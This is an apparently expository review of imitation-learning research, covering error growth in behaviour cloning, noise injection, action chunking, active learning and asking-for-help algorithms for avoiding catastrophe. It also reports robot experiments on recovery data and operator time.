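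Cloning can be unsafe even when the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, as Simchowitz and colleagues showed by constructing such systems. The central idea can be illustrated with two directions of movement, forwards and sideways. The expert's demonstrations show how to respond to forward deviations but contain no sideways ones, and two different sets of physical laws fit them equally well. Suppose the agent copies the expert's forward behaviour and responds to a sideways deviation with some strength a. For one choice of the constants in the proof, each step then multiplies the sideways deviation by a + 1.4 under the first set of laws and by a − 0.9 under the second. The deviation shrinks only if its multiplier is between −1 and 1. The two multipliers are always 2.3 apart, so they can't both be in that range. The best compromise, a = −0.25, gives 1.15 and −1.15,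 and after 50 steps the deviation is over 1,000 times as large as at the start.

In the full theorem, the error in the agent's own runs is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. 1.05ᴴ is about 130 at 100 steps and over two million at 300. It overtakes H² at around 220 steps, which a robot receiving 20 commands a second reaches in 11 seconds. The theorem covers every way of learning from clean demonstrations, provided the resulting agent is "simple", meaning that its average action varies smoothly with the current state, it has no memory, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

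In their simulations of such a system, the agent's error on held-out expert data kept falling during training while its performance in its own runs got worse, so a developer who checked only that error would have missed the problem. Sending random commands also worked better in the long run than any of the trained policies, because the system settles down unless something reacts to it in the wrong way.

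If the system is unstable without the expert, like the broom, the factor rises to 2ᴴ. In the worst case, no method that learns only from clean demonstrations can avoid this, whatever kind of agent it produces. An initial error of one millionth could reach full size in 20 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues designed these worst cases, which depend on the agent not knowing the physical laws. The same researchers also prove that error growth under plain cloning is again limited if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out and the expert's control is stable. Noise is an obvious way to spread out the states.

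### Why noise of a fixed size can be enough

Two of the same researchers later studied that remedy in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), using a simpler recipe than DART. (This is Thomas Zhang, not the Zhang whose group compared ways of training language models on number puzzles.) The developer fixes a noise size σ in advance. The expert gives half the demonstrations normally. In the other half, random noise of that size, equally strong in all directions, is added to every command. The developer then trains a policy once by cloning, with the expert's intended commands as the labels.

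They prove that the squared error over the whole run is then at most about H/σ² times the squared error on the demonstrations. For a fixed σ, this bound grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially, even if the system is unstable without the expert. Nobody has to watch the agent, measure its mistakes or go back to the expert.

The noise does not have to depend on what the agent gets wrong, because both the noise and the agent's errors disturb the system through its commands. The system amplifies disturbances in some directions and absorbs them in others. The noise therefore pushes the system furthest in the directions where the agent's errors would also grow most, and the expert's corrections are most informative there. The recordings contain less information about the other directions, but the agent also needs less, because an agent that stays near the expert's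 path only has to know how the expert responds close to that path.

Choosing the noise level σ involves a trade-off. With very small noise, the recorded states are all nearly the same, and a slight error in learning the commands hides how the expert responds to a deviation, which is why σ² is in the denominator. With large noise, the recordings may miss the states that matter most. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an expert that returns to a target in one step and then stays there. Noise keeps knocking it off the target. If the commands have many components, nearly all random disturbances have about the same length, so the system is almost always about σ away from the target. An agent could copy every noisy demonstration perfectly and still not learn what to do at the target, where it will spend most of its time.

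One clean demonstration fixes that, which is why the mixture is half-and-half. Without clean demonstrations, the bound is roughly E/σ² + σ², where E is the squared error on the demonstrations (leaving out task length and other constants). If E is 0.0001, the bound is smallest at σ = 0.1, where it equals 0.02. With clean demonstrations, the σ² term disappears, and σ can be as large as the smoothness of the system allows. If the system allows σ = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.0004.

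### Acting in chunks

Action chunking is another remedy for systems that are stable by themselves, and it requires no change to the demonstrations. The agent predicts a series of actions and carries out several of them before looking at the state again. Simchowitz and colleagues' stable systems go wrong because the agent reacts badly to its own deviations at every step. If it reacts less often, the deviations have time to fade. For example, if a reaction can at most double a deviation and each step without one removes a tenth of it, seven such steps are enough to offset each reaction, since 2 × 0.9⁷ is about 0.96. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunks of modest length prevent deviations from growing exponentially in this way.

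Chunking fails if the policy has to correct the system constantly. It failed badly on HalfCheetah, where nothing steadies the body between the policy's commands. But it helped a simulated robot arm hang up a tool, because a separate low-level controller kept the arm close to the positions the policy commanded.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, dispute how much of chunking's success comes from this mechanism. They think chunking mainly helps agents with a short memory imitate people, who pause, hesitate and act on things they remember. In their simulated furniture task, a robot inserts a leg into a table top and screws it in. When the demonstrations came from a scripted expert that acted only on what the agent could also observe, agents trained on 200 or more demonstrations did best when they looked again at every step or almost every step.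 Agents trained on 100 demonstrations did best with chunks of four actions, and Zhang and colleagues had used 50 or 100. Both groups may therefore be right if growing errors matter more when demonstrations are scarce, as they are likely to be for a developer with little expert time.

### Fixed noise against DAgger and DART

Zhang and colleagues tested their recipe on HalfCheetah and Humanoid in runs of 300 steps, again with neural networks as experts. They gave every method the same number of training trajectories, but split DAgger's and DART's into five rounds and retrained after each. A single round with large enough noise did about as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and was more reliable than both on Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's weaker results to poor runs by its half-trained policies, and DART's to shaping its noise too aggressively.

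Recording the intended command was essential. At σ = 1, the noise changed each of HalfCheetah's six joint commands by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Agents that learned the altered commands failed badly, while agents that learned the intended ones did better than they did with less noise. The exact share of clean demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

These results are good evidence that answers about the agent's own states are not always necessary, but weaker evidence that fixed noise is better. Five rounds may be too few for DAgger, since infrequent retraining hurt its performance so much in 2017. Zhang and colleagues also tried several noise sizes, and a developer who did this with a human expert would need new demonstrations for each. Their advice to use large noise comes from experiments with programs as experts, while the people at the cupboard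 seem to have had trouble with large noise. They also warn that noise in all directions may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots, and they leave open how much repeated questioning would add.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof requires an expert who can recover from every disturbance the noise causes. In Li and Zhang's cliff task, noise at the edge would make the expert fall, and the recordings would fill with useless time at the bottom. Recoverability limits DAgger in the same way, except that there the learner falls. A shop could add noise to payments in a practice database but not to real ones.

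The expert also has to be smooth, so that a slightly different state calls for only a slightly different command. Many decisions aren't like this. For example, a refund one cent above the agent's limit needs approval, unlike one just below it. Finally, the expert has to act the same way whenever the state is the same. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) criticises DART on similar grounds, because many real tasks have several equally good actions.

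Zeng and colleagues tested noise with an expert that broke this last rule. Their scripted expert for the furniture task had hidden plans and pauses, to imitate a person. They varied the size of the noise and kept between 60% and 90% of the demonstrations clean. Moderate settings raised the success rate both for agents that looked again after every action and for those that carried out eight or more actions at a time, while poor settings lowered it. They mainly wanted to know whether noise would reduce the need for long chunks of actions, as it should if chunks help by limiting the growth of errors, but they found no clear sign that it did.

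They do not consider it a clean test, for three reasons:

- Recent movement would have revealed the noise as well as the expert's intentions, so they removed velocity readings and gave the agent only a single camera frame from each moment. They don't think this biased the result, but it made the set-up unlike their other experiments.
- A disturbance could push the robot back to an earlier position after the expert had moved on to the next stage. The recordings then contained different actions for nearly the same position, which may favour long chunks. They expect the effect to be small, since the noise was at most about 5 millimetres against movements of 25.
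- The later actions in a recorded chunk were responses to disturbances that the agent would not experience when it carried out the chunk. This probably favours short chunks.

### Wrong plans

Noise added to the expert's commands produces slightly wrong movements, but an agent can also move accurately while following the wrong plan. Some of Zeng and colleagues' robots repeatedly lined up a table leg without picking it up. In a simulated kitchen, one reached for the light switch, then changed course towards a knob and hit it.

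Questions may not fix such failures either. Besides noise, Zeng and colleagues tried corrections, using a version of DAgger in which a person marked the moment a failed run first went wrong and the scripted expert took over from there. Three rounds of 40 corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and trouble with the screwing. The loops remained when the expert had hidden plans, because an agent that sees two frames can't tell how long it has been lining up the leg, and the corrections depended on that same hidden information. A longer memory helped. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best agents that saw 12 to 20 frames succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best that saw two.

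A language-model agent usually has the whole conversation in its state, so it should be less prone to this problem. Its wrong plans are more likely to come from misreading a rule or making something up, and those mistakes are hard to reproduce with random noise. For discrete choices, such as which button to press, Laskey and colleagues give a formula that replaces the expert's action with a random one as often as the policy disagrees with her. If the refund agent disagrees on 3% of steps, software would replace 3% of the support worker's actions. The formula matches how often the agent is wrong but not what it does instead. A random action might open an unrelated order, which she would close, but it would hardly ever tell a customer that Finance already has the request.

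The exponential lower bound doesn't apply to such an agent either, since it chooses among a finite set of words and can match the expert exactly. Noise is therefore less useful for an agent that handles refunds than for a walking robot. A developer can instead set up a particular mistake for the expert to correct, or write it into a practice conversation, but someone has to think of the mistake first, which DAgger doesn't require.

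## Proofs about when to ask, and about mistakes that cannot be undone

DAgger and STAGGER ask the expert about the agent's states without checking whether her earlier answers already show what to do there. An agent that chose its questions well might need far fewer. If it also asked before acting, the expert could prevent mistakes as well as correct them, which matters most when mistakes cannot be undone.

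### Choosing which cases to label

In active learning, the learner chooses which unlabelled cases the expert should label. Suppose the support worker refunds late parcels once the delay passes a certain length, and the agent has to find her cut-off. The shop has 1,000 old tickets about late parcels, sorted by delay, and somewhere in the list her answer changes from no to yes. The agent asks about the middle ticket, discards the half that her answer settles, and repeats this with the remaining tickets. Ten questions are enough, since 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000.

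If the tickets to label were picked at random, the agent would need about 1,000 labels to reach the same precision, an error on roughly one ticket in a thousand. In general, reaching an error rate of ε takes about 1/ε labels when the examples are picked at random, but only about log(1/ε) when the agent chooses them. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) treats this as the standard example of an exponential saving. An agent that chooses still needs all 1,000 tickets, but the support worker spends no time on the ones left unlabelled. She could also answer the ten questions before release, because they concern old tickets rather than live customers.

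*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) shows that the saving can easily disappear. Suppose she refuses refunds on just one of 1,000 equally popular products, and nothing about that product marks it out. Each answer settles only one product, so the agent asks about 500 questions on average before it finds the exception, whatever order it chooses. Dasgupta proves this for cases spread around a circle, where the expert's answer differs on one small arc. Finding an arc that covers a share i of the cases takes about 1/i questions. Once the agent has an example from inside the arc, binary search finds both ends with about log(1/ε) more. A recorded demonstration of the exception would remove the need for the first search, which is a reason to record some ordinary work before asking anything.

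Both examples assume that one of the candidate rules matches the expert perfectly. For two decades, theorists didn't know whether choosing the questions always helps when no candidate is perfect. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, proved that it does. For every family of candidate rules, the main term in the number of labels is the main term for random labelling multiplied by a factor proportional to the best candidate's error rate. If the best candidate errs on 5% of cases, the main term shrinks to about a twentieth. This doesn't help with the odd product, because a perfect rule exists there, so the main term is zero and all the labels come from the smaller terms.

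### Asking only when the answer could change the action

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, extended this approach to tasks with many steps. Their expert is noisy. In each state she has a most likely action but sometimes picks another, and the agent has to match a policy that always takes her most likely action. At each step:

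1. The agent estimates how likely the expert would be to choose each action, and takes the likeliest.
2. It calculates the margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities.
3. It works out how wrong the estimate could be in this state. To do so, it considers every candidate model that stays close to its estimates in the states the expert has already labelled, and finds the largest disagreement.
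4. If an error of that size could put a different action on top, the agent asks the expert and updates its estimate. Otherwise it moves on without a label.

Suppose the agent estimates a 70% probability that the expert would approve a refund and a 30% probability that she would refuse it, a margin of 40 points. If the margin could be off by at most 25 points, approval is still more likely, and the agent doesn't ask. If it could be off by 50, refusal might be more likely, so the agent asks. A simpler rule, such as asking whenever the top action has a probability below 90%, would keep sending her this kind of ticket forever, because she approves some and refuses others.

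The number of questions depends on how clear-cut her choices are. Suppose the margin is at least m in every state that her most likely actions lead to. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the agent asks at most

H²·E·log B / m²

questions over its whole life, where H is again the task length and B is now the number of candidate models for each step. Its total loss, including everything it loses while learning, is at most about H²·log B/m². Neither amount grows with the number of tasks, except through the logarithmic factors, so the agent asks about an ever smaller share of its work. The bound on questions is 16 times as large for an expert who picks her favourite of two actions 55% of the time (m = 0.1) as for one who does so 70% of the time (m = 0.4).

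E, the eluder dimension, is the length of the longest sequence of states in which, at each new state, some candidate that has closely matched the expert so far could still differ noticeably from her. E can be nearly as large as B, as in the odd-product example, where any of the 1,000 products could be the exception until the agent has asked about it. Sekhari and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method with a comparably small loss must ask a number of questions that grows with E.

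The condition on m applies only to states that follow from the expert's own most likely actions, not to states the agent reaches by mistake. A human driver, for example, is probably confident on familiar roads but may not be in a rare emergency. A direct analysis of DAgger would require her to be confident in both. Sekhari and colleagues, who give this example, avoid that requirement by counting only the agent's first departure from the expert's path, as in the argument for cloning.

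Recordings of a noisy expert can be far less useful. Sekhari and colleagues construct a task of H steps in which learning from such recordings alone takes on the order of 2ᴴ demonstrations, or about a billion for 30 steps, although the expert's margin is above 1/4 everywhere on her path. The gap is even larger than the one Sriraman and colleagues later found for an expert who slips. Sekhari and colleagues tested their algorithm only on a simple task, balancing a pole on a simulated cart, where it matched methods that always ask while asking far fewer questions.

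In this algorithm, however, the agent acts first and asks afterwards. That is good enough for learning, and a fixed total loss is small when spread over a million tickets. But the guarantee allows part of that loss to be a payment that nobody can recover.

### Chances that multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model catastrophes, which they define as any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors and crashed robotic vehicles. On each of T steps, the agent sees a state and either acts or asks the expert, whom they call a mentor. If it asks, the expert's action takes effect. An action's payoff is the chance that it causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe on all T steps is the product of the payoffs.

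Multiplying the chances of getting through each step sets a much stricter standard than averaging them. Suppose an agent takes a 1% risk on 100 steps out of a million and no risk on the others. Its average risk per step is only one in a million, but its chance of getting through every step is about 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore compare the expert's chance of getting through all T steps with the agent's. They want the gap to approach zero as T grows, along with the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

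The agent can learn only from the expert's answers. It never observes the payoffs, since in practice people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It also can't safely experiment, because any untried action might be disastrous.

To apply those answers to new states, the agent needs some connection between states. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning that what the expert did in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. Specifically, if the agent in state x copies what the expert did in state x′, the payoff differs from that of the expert's own action in x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, copying adds at most one percentage point of risk.

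The distance measure can differ from the obvious one, but it must place refunds just below the agent's limit far from refunds just above it. The agent must be able to tell how far its present state is from the nearest relevant state that the expert has already dealt with, but it doesn't need to know L or how the measure works.

### Why asking occasionally can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation, no method is safe in every case if the agent's rate of asking questions approaches zero. In some cases, the agent's chance of catastrophe then approaches 100%, even though the expert is perfectly safe.

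The proof arranges the states along a line and cuts the line into sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and a separate coin toss decides which is which, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the others. The risky action is harmless at the edges of a section and most harmful in the middle, which keeps the example consistent with local generalisation.

With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025%. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections without an answer and guesses wrong in about half of them. That makes about 450,000 wrong steps, and the chance of surviving them all is about 0.001%. The proof uses a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of steps, because each mistake would be nearly harmless with many more sections and the agent could ask about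 every section if there were many fewer.

### When the rate of questions and the added risk both vanish

The expert's policy has no pattern because coin tosses determine it. Plaut and colleagues exclude this case from their positive result by requiring her policy to come from a known family that is not too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of states for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers. For cut-off rules like the one about late parcels it is 1, because under any cut-off, if a delay earns a refund, so does every longer one. For the coin-toss policies it equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

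A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are partly random, meaning that an opponent can make some states more likely but can't concentrate on a few. If an opponent can choose every state exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner. Cut-off rules don't meet this stricter condition, because the opponent can always pick a delay between the longest one refused so far and the shortest one refunded. A determined fraudster is closer to such an opponent than an ordinary customer is.

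When either condition holds, the following procedure works:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random moments it asks the expert a question and lowers the weights of candidates that disagree with her answer.
2. At each step it chooses a candidate, usually at random according to the weights, and notes the action that candidate picks.
3. It looks for a sufficiently similar earlier state in which the expert chose that same action. If it finds none, it asks and takes her action.
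4. If it finds one, it takes the candidate's action.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from the expert, and the search for a similar state limits the damage each time. The added risk is at most roughly the number of departures, times L, times the greatest distance at which the agent still counts two states as similar. Plaut and colleagues shrink that distance as T grows, fast enough that the added risk approaches zero but slowly enough that the agent eventually acts alone on most steps. An agent meant to run longer is therefore more cautious from the start and asks more questions in total, though on a smaller share of its steps.

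The guarantee is relative to the expert. If she would eventually cause a catastrophe herself, the agent may too.

### When one action shapes everything afterwards

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and its performance is compared with what the expert would do in the same states. That comparison can hide the worst effects of a mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. One leads to "Heaven", where rewards are always high, and the other to "Hell", where they are always low. An agent without help can't tell which is which. Once it is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so it would score as well as possible in a comparison limited to the states it visits.

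They instead run the expert and the agent separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. The agent is never reset, may never see the same state twice, and has to do its job well while avoiding disaster. They prove that, under conditions like those in the 2024 paper, the average reward gap per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question can still both approach zero.

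The same asking procedure works here because it never uses the payoffs. Its guarantee holds for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalisation, including one where the catastrophe is drifting into worse states than the expert would reach. If rewards also satisfy local generalisation, the total reward gap over T steps is at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk.

These guarantees weaken as states become more complicated. If describing a state takes n numbers, the bound on questions over T steps grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, over a million steps this allows questions on about 3% of steps when n = 1 and 53% when n = 10. A customer's message would normally take many more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and that it needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar states,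 which nobody has.

### Deferring when hypotheses disagree

A Bayesian agent can recognise unfamiliar states by how much its hypotheses disagree, instead of by distance. It starts with a prior weight on each hypothesis about the world or the expert, and updates the weights as evidence arrives.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can defer to an expert but seeks reward rather than copying anyone. The agent considers its most probable models of the world, adding them in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It tends to defer to the expert when her actions might earn much more than that plan, and always defers when every plan could end with no reward at all. In the long run it does at least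 as well as the expert, and the probability of deferring approaches zero.

Their safety theorem covers harms that the designers never thought to list. Take any event that hasn't happened yet, such as sending money to an account not named on the order. The agent's models include an alternative that makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, but in which the event ends all reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two models before then. If β is high enough to keep the alternative model under consideration, the agent won't cause the event, although the expert still might. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the alternative model's prior weight. If that weight is one in ten thousand, a failure rate below 1% requires β to be above 99.9999%.

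The same caution applies to harmless novelties, which also have twins. The theory also sets no limit on how many questions the agent asks before it no longer needs help, and the calculations are practical only with very simple models.

An imitator can use disagreement more directly. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent keeps a set of plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns a 70% probability to the support worker approving a refund, and another assigns 50%. The agent approves with probability 50%, refuses with probability 30%, and asks her in the remaining 20% of cases. Questions become rare as the models converge.

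In the paper's toy example, an agent learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who leave if the choices clearly don't suit them. The agent started with about half a million models of the expert. Over 32,768 steps it asked 487 questions on average, and no client left in 20 runs. Clients wanted a restaurant on three steps in eight, so its questions covered roughly 4% of requests.

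Cohen and colleagues prove a much looser guarantee than this one. It limits the sum, over the agent's whole life, of the cube of its probability of asking at each step. In the toy example, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight, so the proof shows only that questions eventually become rare. They also prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the expert always in charge, it remains unlikely with the agent. This result doesn't require the environment to restart, so it could apply to a sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client after a blunder. But the agent's models must include the true expert, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic.

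### Gaps in the recordings

No amount of recorded work can show which action is right in a state unlike any in the recordings. In the coin-toss example, both actions fit the data equally well in any state where the expert has given no answer, so an agent that can't ask has to guess every time it returns to that state.

The number of such gaps falls slowly as recordings are added. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 equally common kinds of ticket, each needing one decision, and the right decision for one kind gives no clue to any other. If the support worker records 30,000 random tickets, about 500 kinds will be missing. Reducing the expected number of missing kinds to one would take about 92,000 recordings in total. An agent that could recognise the missing kinds would need about 500 questions, one for each kind.

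Recordings still take less expert time than questions for covering common kinds of ticket. At the refund desk, one question takes as much time as four recordings, so starting with no recordings and asking about all 10,000 kinds would take as much time as 40,000 recordings. The fastest plan is to record until only one ticket in four shows a new kind, after about 14,000 tickets, and then answer about 2,500 questions. This takes as much time as about 24,000 recordings. The numbers would be different with real tickets, whose kinds overlap and differ in frequency, but recording would still become less worthwhile as new kinds grew rarer.

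The theorists also expect recordings to help. Plaut and colleagues start their agent with no data, and suggest that initial recordings could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks. Cohen and Hutter, and Cohen and colleagues, point out that if the expert acts alone for a while first, the agent usually begins with much more weight on the truth, which improves their bounds.

But the agent has to recognise a gap before it acts. If it mistakes one in ten of the 2,500 missing kinds for something familiar, it will guess how to handle 250 kinds without asking anyone. Checking for disagreement among hypotheses can miss gaps too, because hypotheses that are all wrong may lead to the same wrong action. If that action is a payment that can't be recovered, a later correction helps only with future tickets.

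Having the expert watch the agent and step in when necessary doesn't fully solve this. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. For example, a support worker who always pays the right account might still not notice that an agent is about to pay the wrong one.

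## Robot experiments: what an hour of human time buys

The proofs measure human effort in labels, demonstrations or questions, but an employer pays for hours. Robotics has some of the best evidence on hours, because human operators usually give the demonstrations and researchers can time them. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define human efficiency as the improvement in a robot's success rate and throughput per unit of human labour and time. Most experiments are less strict and either hold the number of recordings fixed or count only the minutes when a person is controlling the robot.

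Experiments usually compare two ways for a remote operator to train a robot. In behaviour cloning, she performs the whole task many times. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), she lets a partly trained robot try, takes control when it is about to fail, and hands control back afterwards. Unlike in plain DAgger, her commands replace the robot's, and only the stretches she controls become training data.

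### Going back before going on

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changed what the operator does after taking control. In one task, a two-armed robot hangs up a child's polo shirt. It lifts a hanger off a rack, passes it to the other gripper, works it into the right side of the collar and then the left, and hangs the shirt on the rack.

Suppose the hanger misses the collar. An operator using HG-DAgger would typically push on from there until the hanger was in. Under RaC she does the following:

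1. She moves the robot back to a familiar position, meaning one that full demonstrations pass through earlier in the task.
2. She completes the current sub-task from that position.
3. She ends the run, even if later sub-tasks remain.

Returning to a familiar position is easier to learn than inserting the hanger, because the robot can restart from many positions but only a narrow range of movements gets the hanger into the collar. Once it has returned, the robot can use what it learned from the demonstrations, which cover that position well. It can also try repeatedly. If each attempt works 60% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of three works 94% of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a shirt that lies awkwardly may still lie awkwardly on the next try.

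Ordinary recordings contain few examples of going back. In a sample from DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, Hu and colleagues found a recovery in only 3.7% of runs. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot data, still lists collecting failures and recoveries as an open problem. Letting operators intervene doesn't automatically fill the gap. In a simulated assembly task, operators who could intervene as they liked recorded three to ten times as much pushing on as going back. When they had to go back first, they recorded one to two times as much.

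Ending the run keeps the robot from starting the next sub-task with the hanger where a skilled human has just put it, which is somewhere the robot might seldom leave it on its own. If the run continued, later corrections could cover states the robot rarely reaches by itself. They would also take time away from the early sub-tasks, which have to succeed before the later ones matter. In the assembly task, ending runs early improved results even when operators didn't have to go back first.

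The robots backed out and retried more often as training went on, and their success rates rose too. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. But the later robots had also trained on more data, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retrying.

### Five hours against 89

With 5 hours of data, the RaC robot hung up the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, succeeded 75.0% of the time after training on 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours of data.

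Hu and colleagues estimated the 89 hours by assuming that each demonstration took a minute. ALOHA Unleashed had also trained on 3,313 demonstrations of a messier version of the task, which would add 55 hours at the same rate. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of shirt, hanger and rack, but a different robot and a different neural network. Either difference could account for part of the gap.

They also ran a controlled comparison in which every policy had the same robot, network and budget of recorded frames. RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations, and HG-DAgger fell between the two. The twofold figure is a better guide than the eighteenfold one to what the method itself contributes, but it comes only from shirt-hanging, because collecting enough full demonstrations for the other real tasks would have been impractical.

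Even the controlled comparison leaves out some of the operator's time. In the published procedure, a run that the robot completes without help doesn't count toward the human budget, although it goes into the training data and an operator has to be ready to intervene. Once the robot succeeds 75% of the time, the operator watches three such runs for every one that counts toward the budget.

### Failures staged by hand

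Hu and colleagues considered asking operators to set up failures on purpose and record how to recover from them. They expected this to work poorly because different policies make different mistakes, and people may stage failures that a given policy would never run into. They didn't test this prediction.

In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) staged failures, mostly without a robot. A person wearing cameras on the head and wrists would set up a failure, such as a brush that has just missed its tube, and record themselves correcting it with their bare hands. People recorded about 517 of these recoveries an hour, counting time spent on setup, resets and discarded attempts. When they staged the failures on a robot and steered it through the recovery, they recorded 49 an hour.

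A robot can't directly copy the films, because a gripper moves and touches things differently from a hand. EgoRecovery therefore reduces each moment of a recovery to four numbers that describe how much correcting movement remains over the next short stretch, but not its direction. The policy learns to predict these numbers from both filmed and robot recoveries, and learns the actual movements from robot data alone. It also estimates whether a recovery is needed. When it estimates that none is needed, the four numbers have almost no effect on what the robot does.

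Ge and colleagues tested four tabletop tasks: putting a brush in a tube, sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and emptying it, fitting a disk into a groove, and stacking two cubes. Each percentage below comes from 80 runs, 20 per task. The hours are per task and are calculated from the average recording rates.

| Training data for each task | Operator hours | Success from a normal start | Success from a staged failure |
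|---|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 0.8 | 37.5% | 0% |
| The same, plus 300 filmed successes | 1.4 | 45.0% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, 300 filmed recoveries | 1.4 | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries | 1.8 | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same, plus 300 filmed successes | 2.4 | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries, 300 filmed recoveries, simply mixed | 2.4 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
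| The same data, with EgoRecovery | 2.4 | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Robots trained only on successes never recovered from a staged failure. Adding filmed recoveries barely helped unless the training data also included some recoveries recorded on the robot. *Hand2Robot* (2026) found a similar pattern with ordinary demonstrations. Training on 100 demonstrations by hand gave 8.3% success, 20 on the robot gave 48.3%, and the two together gave 80.0%.

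In the operator time it takes to film 300 recoveries, people could record about 30 more on the robot. A policy trained on 80 robot recoveries and no filmed ones succeeded from 60% of staged failures, compared with 85% for one trained on 50 robot recoveries and 300 filmed ones. Shifting further towards filming didn't help, as 20 robot recoveries and 600 filmed ones gave 75%. Ge and colleagues trained each policy only once, so the best mixture could easily be somewhat different, but the gap between 60% and 85% is too large to be due to chance in the test runs.

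### Guessing what a robot will get wrong

Ge and colleagues staged the test failures too, so the 85% result doesn't refute Hu and colleagues. They varied the exact positions but used the same kinds of failure as in the training data. A robot might do well on this test and still be unable to recover from a mistake nobody thought to stage.

The runs from a normal start are more informative because any failure in them comes from the robot's own mistakes. With 300 filmed successes, the robot completed 51 of 80 such runs. With 300 filmed recoveries, it completed 57 when the data were simply mixed and 64 with EgoRecovery. Staged recoveries therefore probably help with some real errors, although the difference between 51 and 57 could be chance, and EgoRecovery changed the policy's design as well as its data. The tasks are also short and have a few obvious ways to fail, such as a brush missing the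 tube, whereas a shirt can slip and fold in many ways.

People can misjudge where a robot will fail, even on simple tasks. Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, trained a robot to put a disk on a Tower of Hanoi pole with 2 millimetres to spare, and a simulated robot to place a nut on a peg. The robots mostly failed when picking the object up, although the precise fit at the end seems harder. The first nut policy grasped the nut 30% of the time and, after a successful grasp, placed it 84% of the time. An operator who had staged only failed insertions would have spent much of her time on the easier half of the task.

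The two positions are compatible if someone watches the robot before staging anything. A few dozen runs might reveal the common kinds of failure, and people could then film hundreds of variations by hand. Zhai and colleagues do something similar on the robots themselves, with the person on the floor resetting scenes to arrangements in which the policy often fails. A shop could likewise have its support worker correct many versions of the false promises its refund agent makes on practice tickets. Neither Hu's group nor Ge's has compared a robot trained on staged recoveries with one trained on the same number of hours of interventions. That comparison would show how much watching the robot adds.

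### The time spent watching

Yan and colleagues measured how long operators took to collect each kind of data. They started each task with 20 or 25 demonstrations, then added the same number of either full demonstrations or corrections. Operators gave the corrections through a small arm that mirrors the robot's movements, so the two are aligned when a person takes over. The first two tasks in the table are simulated, and each success rate comes from 50 runs.

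| Task | Time for full demonstrations | Time for corrections | Success with more demonstrations | Success with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 502 s | 190 s | 64% | 72% |
| Placing a nut | 714 s | 313 s | 46% | 56% |
| Sorting cubes | 1,233 s | 253 s | 40% | 64% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 474 s | 227 s | 60% | 86% |

Corrections took between a fifth and half as much time and produced robots that performed better. The results also depended on the equipment used to make the corrections. On the Tower of Hanoi task, success rose to only 66% with a keyboard and to 74% with a virtual-reality controller.

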